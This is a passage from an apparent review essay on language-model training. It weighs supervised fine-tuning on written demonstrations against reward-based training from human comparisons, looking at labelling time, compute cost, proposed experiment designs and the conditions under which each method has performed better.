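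A rough calculation shows why the missing test matters. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers spent thousands of hours on comparisons. If the total was 3,000 hours, or just under three minutes per comparison, and a careful summary takes ten minutes to write, they could have written 18,000 summaries in the same time. That is far fewer than the roughly 120,000 Reddit summaries the SFT model learned from, but trained labellers would have written them to the same standard that other labellers later used to judge the models. LIMA's success with 1,000 examples and the weak results from FLAN and T0 both suggest that such a set could have made a much stronger baseline.

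Meta's experience suggests the opposite. Once the SFT model wrote about as well as its annotators, more demonstrations of the same quality could improve it little, while comparisons could still identify its better answers. Both arguments could be right, with demonstrations being the better use of annotators' time at first and comparisons later. The balance would also depend on the task. Choosing between two condolence letters takes seconds and writing one takes minutes, but checking a long technical report may take nearly as long as writing it.

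Training with a reward takes computation as well as labelling. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser with RL took about 320 GPU-days. A test that equalised labelling time but ignored this computation would still be biased towards the reward.

An informative experiment would have the same labellers spend equal time writing demonstrations and comparing responses, using the same prompts, and have other people judge the results. It should also include a third model, fine-tuned on the responses that labellers preferred in the comparisons. If that model matched the one trained with a reward, the benefit would come from the labellers' judgements rather than from how training used them. Swamy and colleagues' experiments did not include such a model.

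### Where each method has done better

SFT has done better than training with a reward when demonstrations were close to perfect and the starting model rarely produced anything worth rewarding, as in Sagtani and Garg's diagnosis tasks. It has also done better when the reward left out something the test measured, such as word limits and formatting in RLSR. SFT on references from many people has also preserved more variety than preference training tends to, which is useful when a developer wants varied output.

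Rewards have helped most when people could recognise better answers than those in the available demonstrations. Labellers could tell, for example, that Reddit users' summaries were mediocre. The model must also produce answers that differ in quality, so that the scores can distinguish between them, and the judge needs information that the policy lacks. Dash and colleagues' small model gained over 10 points with a stronger model as judge, but did not improve when it judged with its own starting abilities. The evidence that rewards help on unfamiliar prompts is strongest where the prompts differ most from the training data.

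Nearly all the successful reward-trained models in these experiments had SFT first, so the experiments show what a reward adds to demonstrations but not whether it could replace them. When Sagtani and Garg tried RL without demonstrations, it scored about 50 points lower than SFT.
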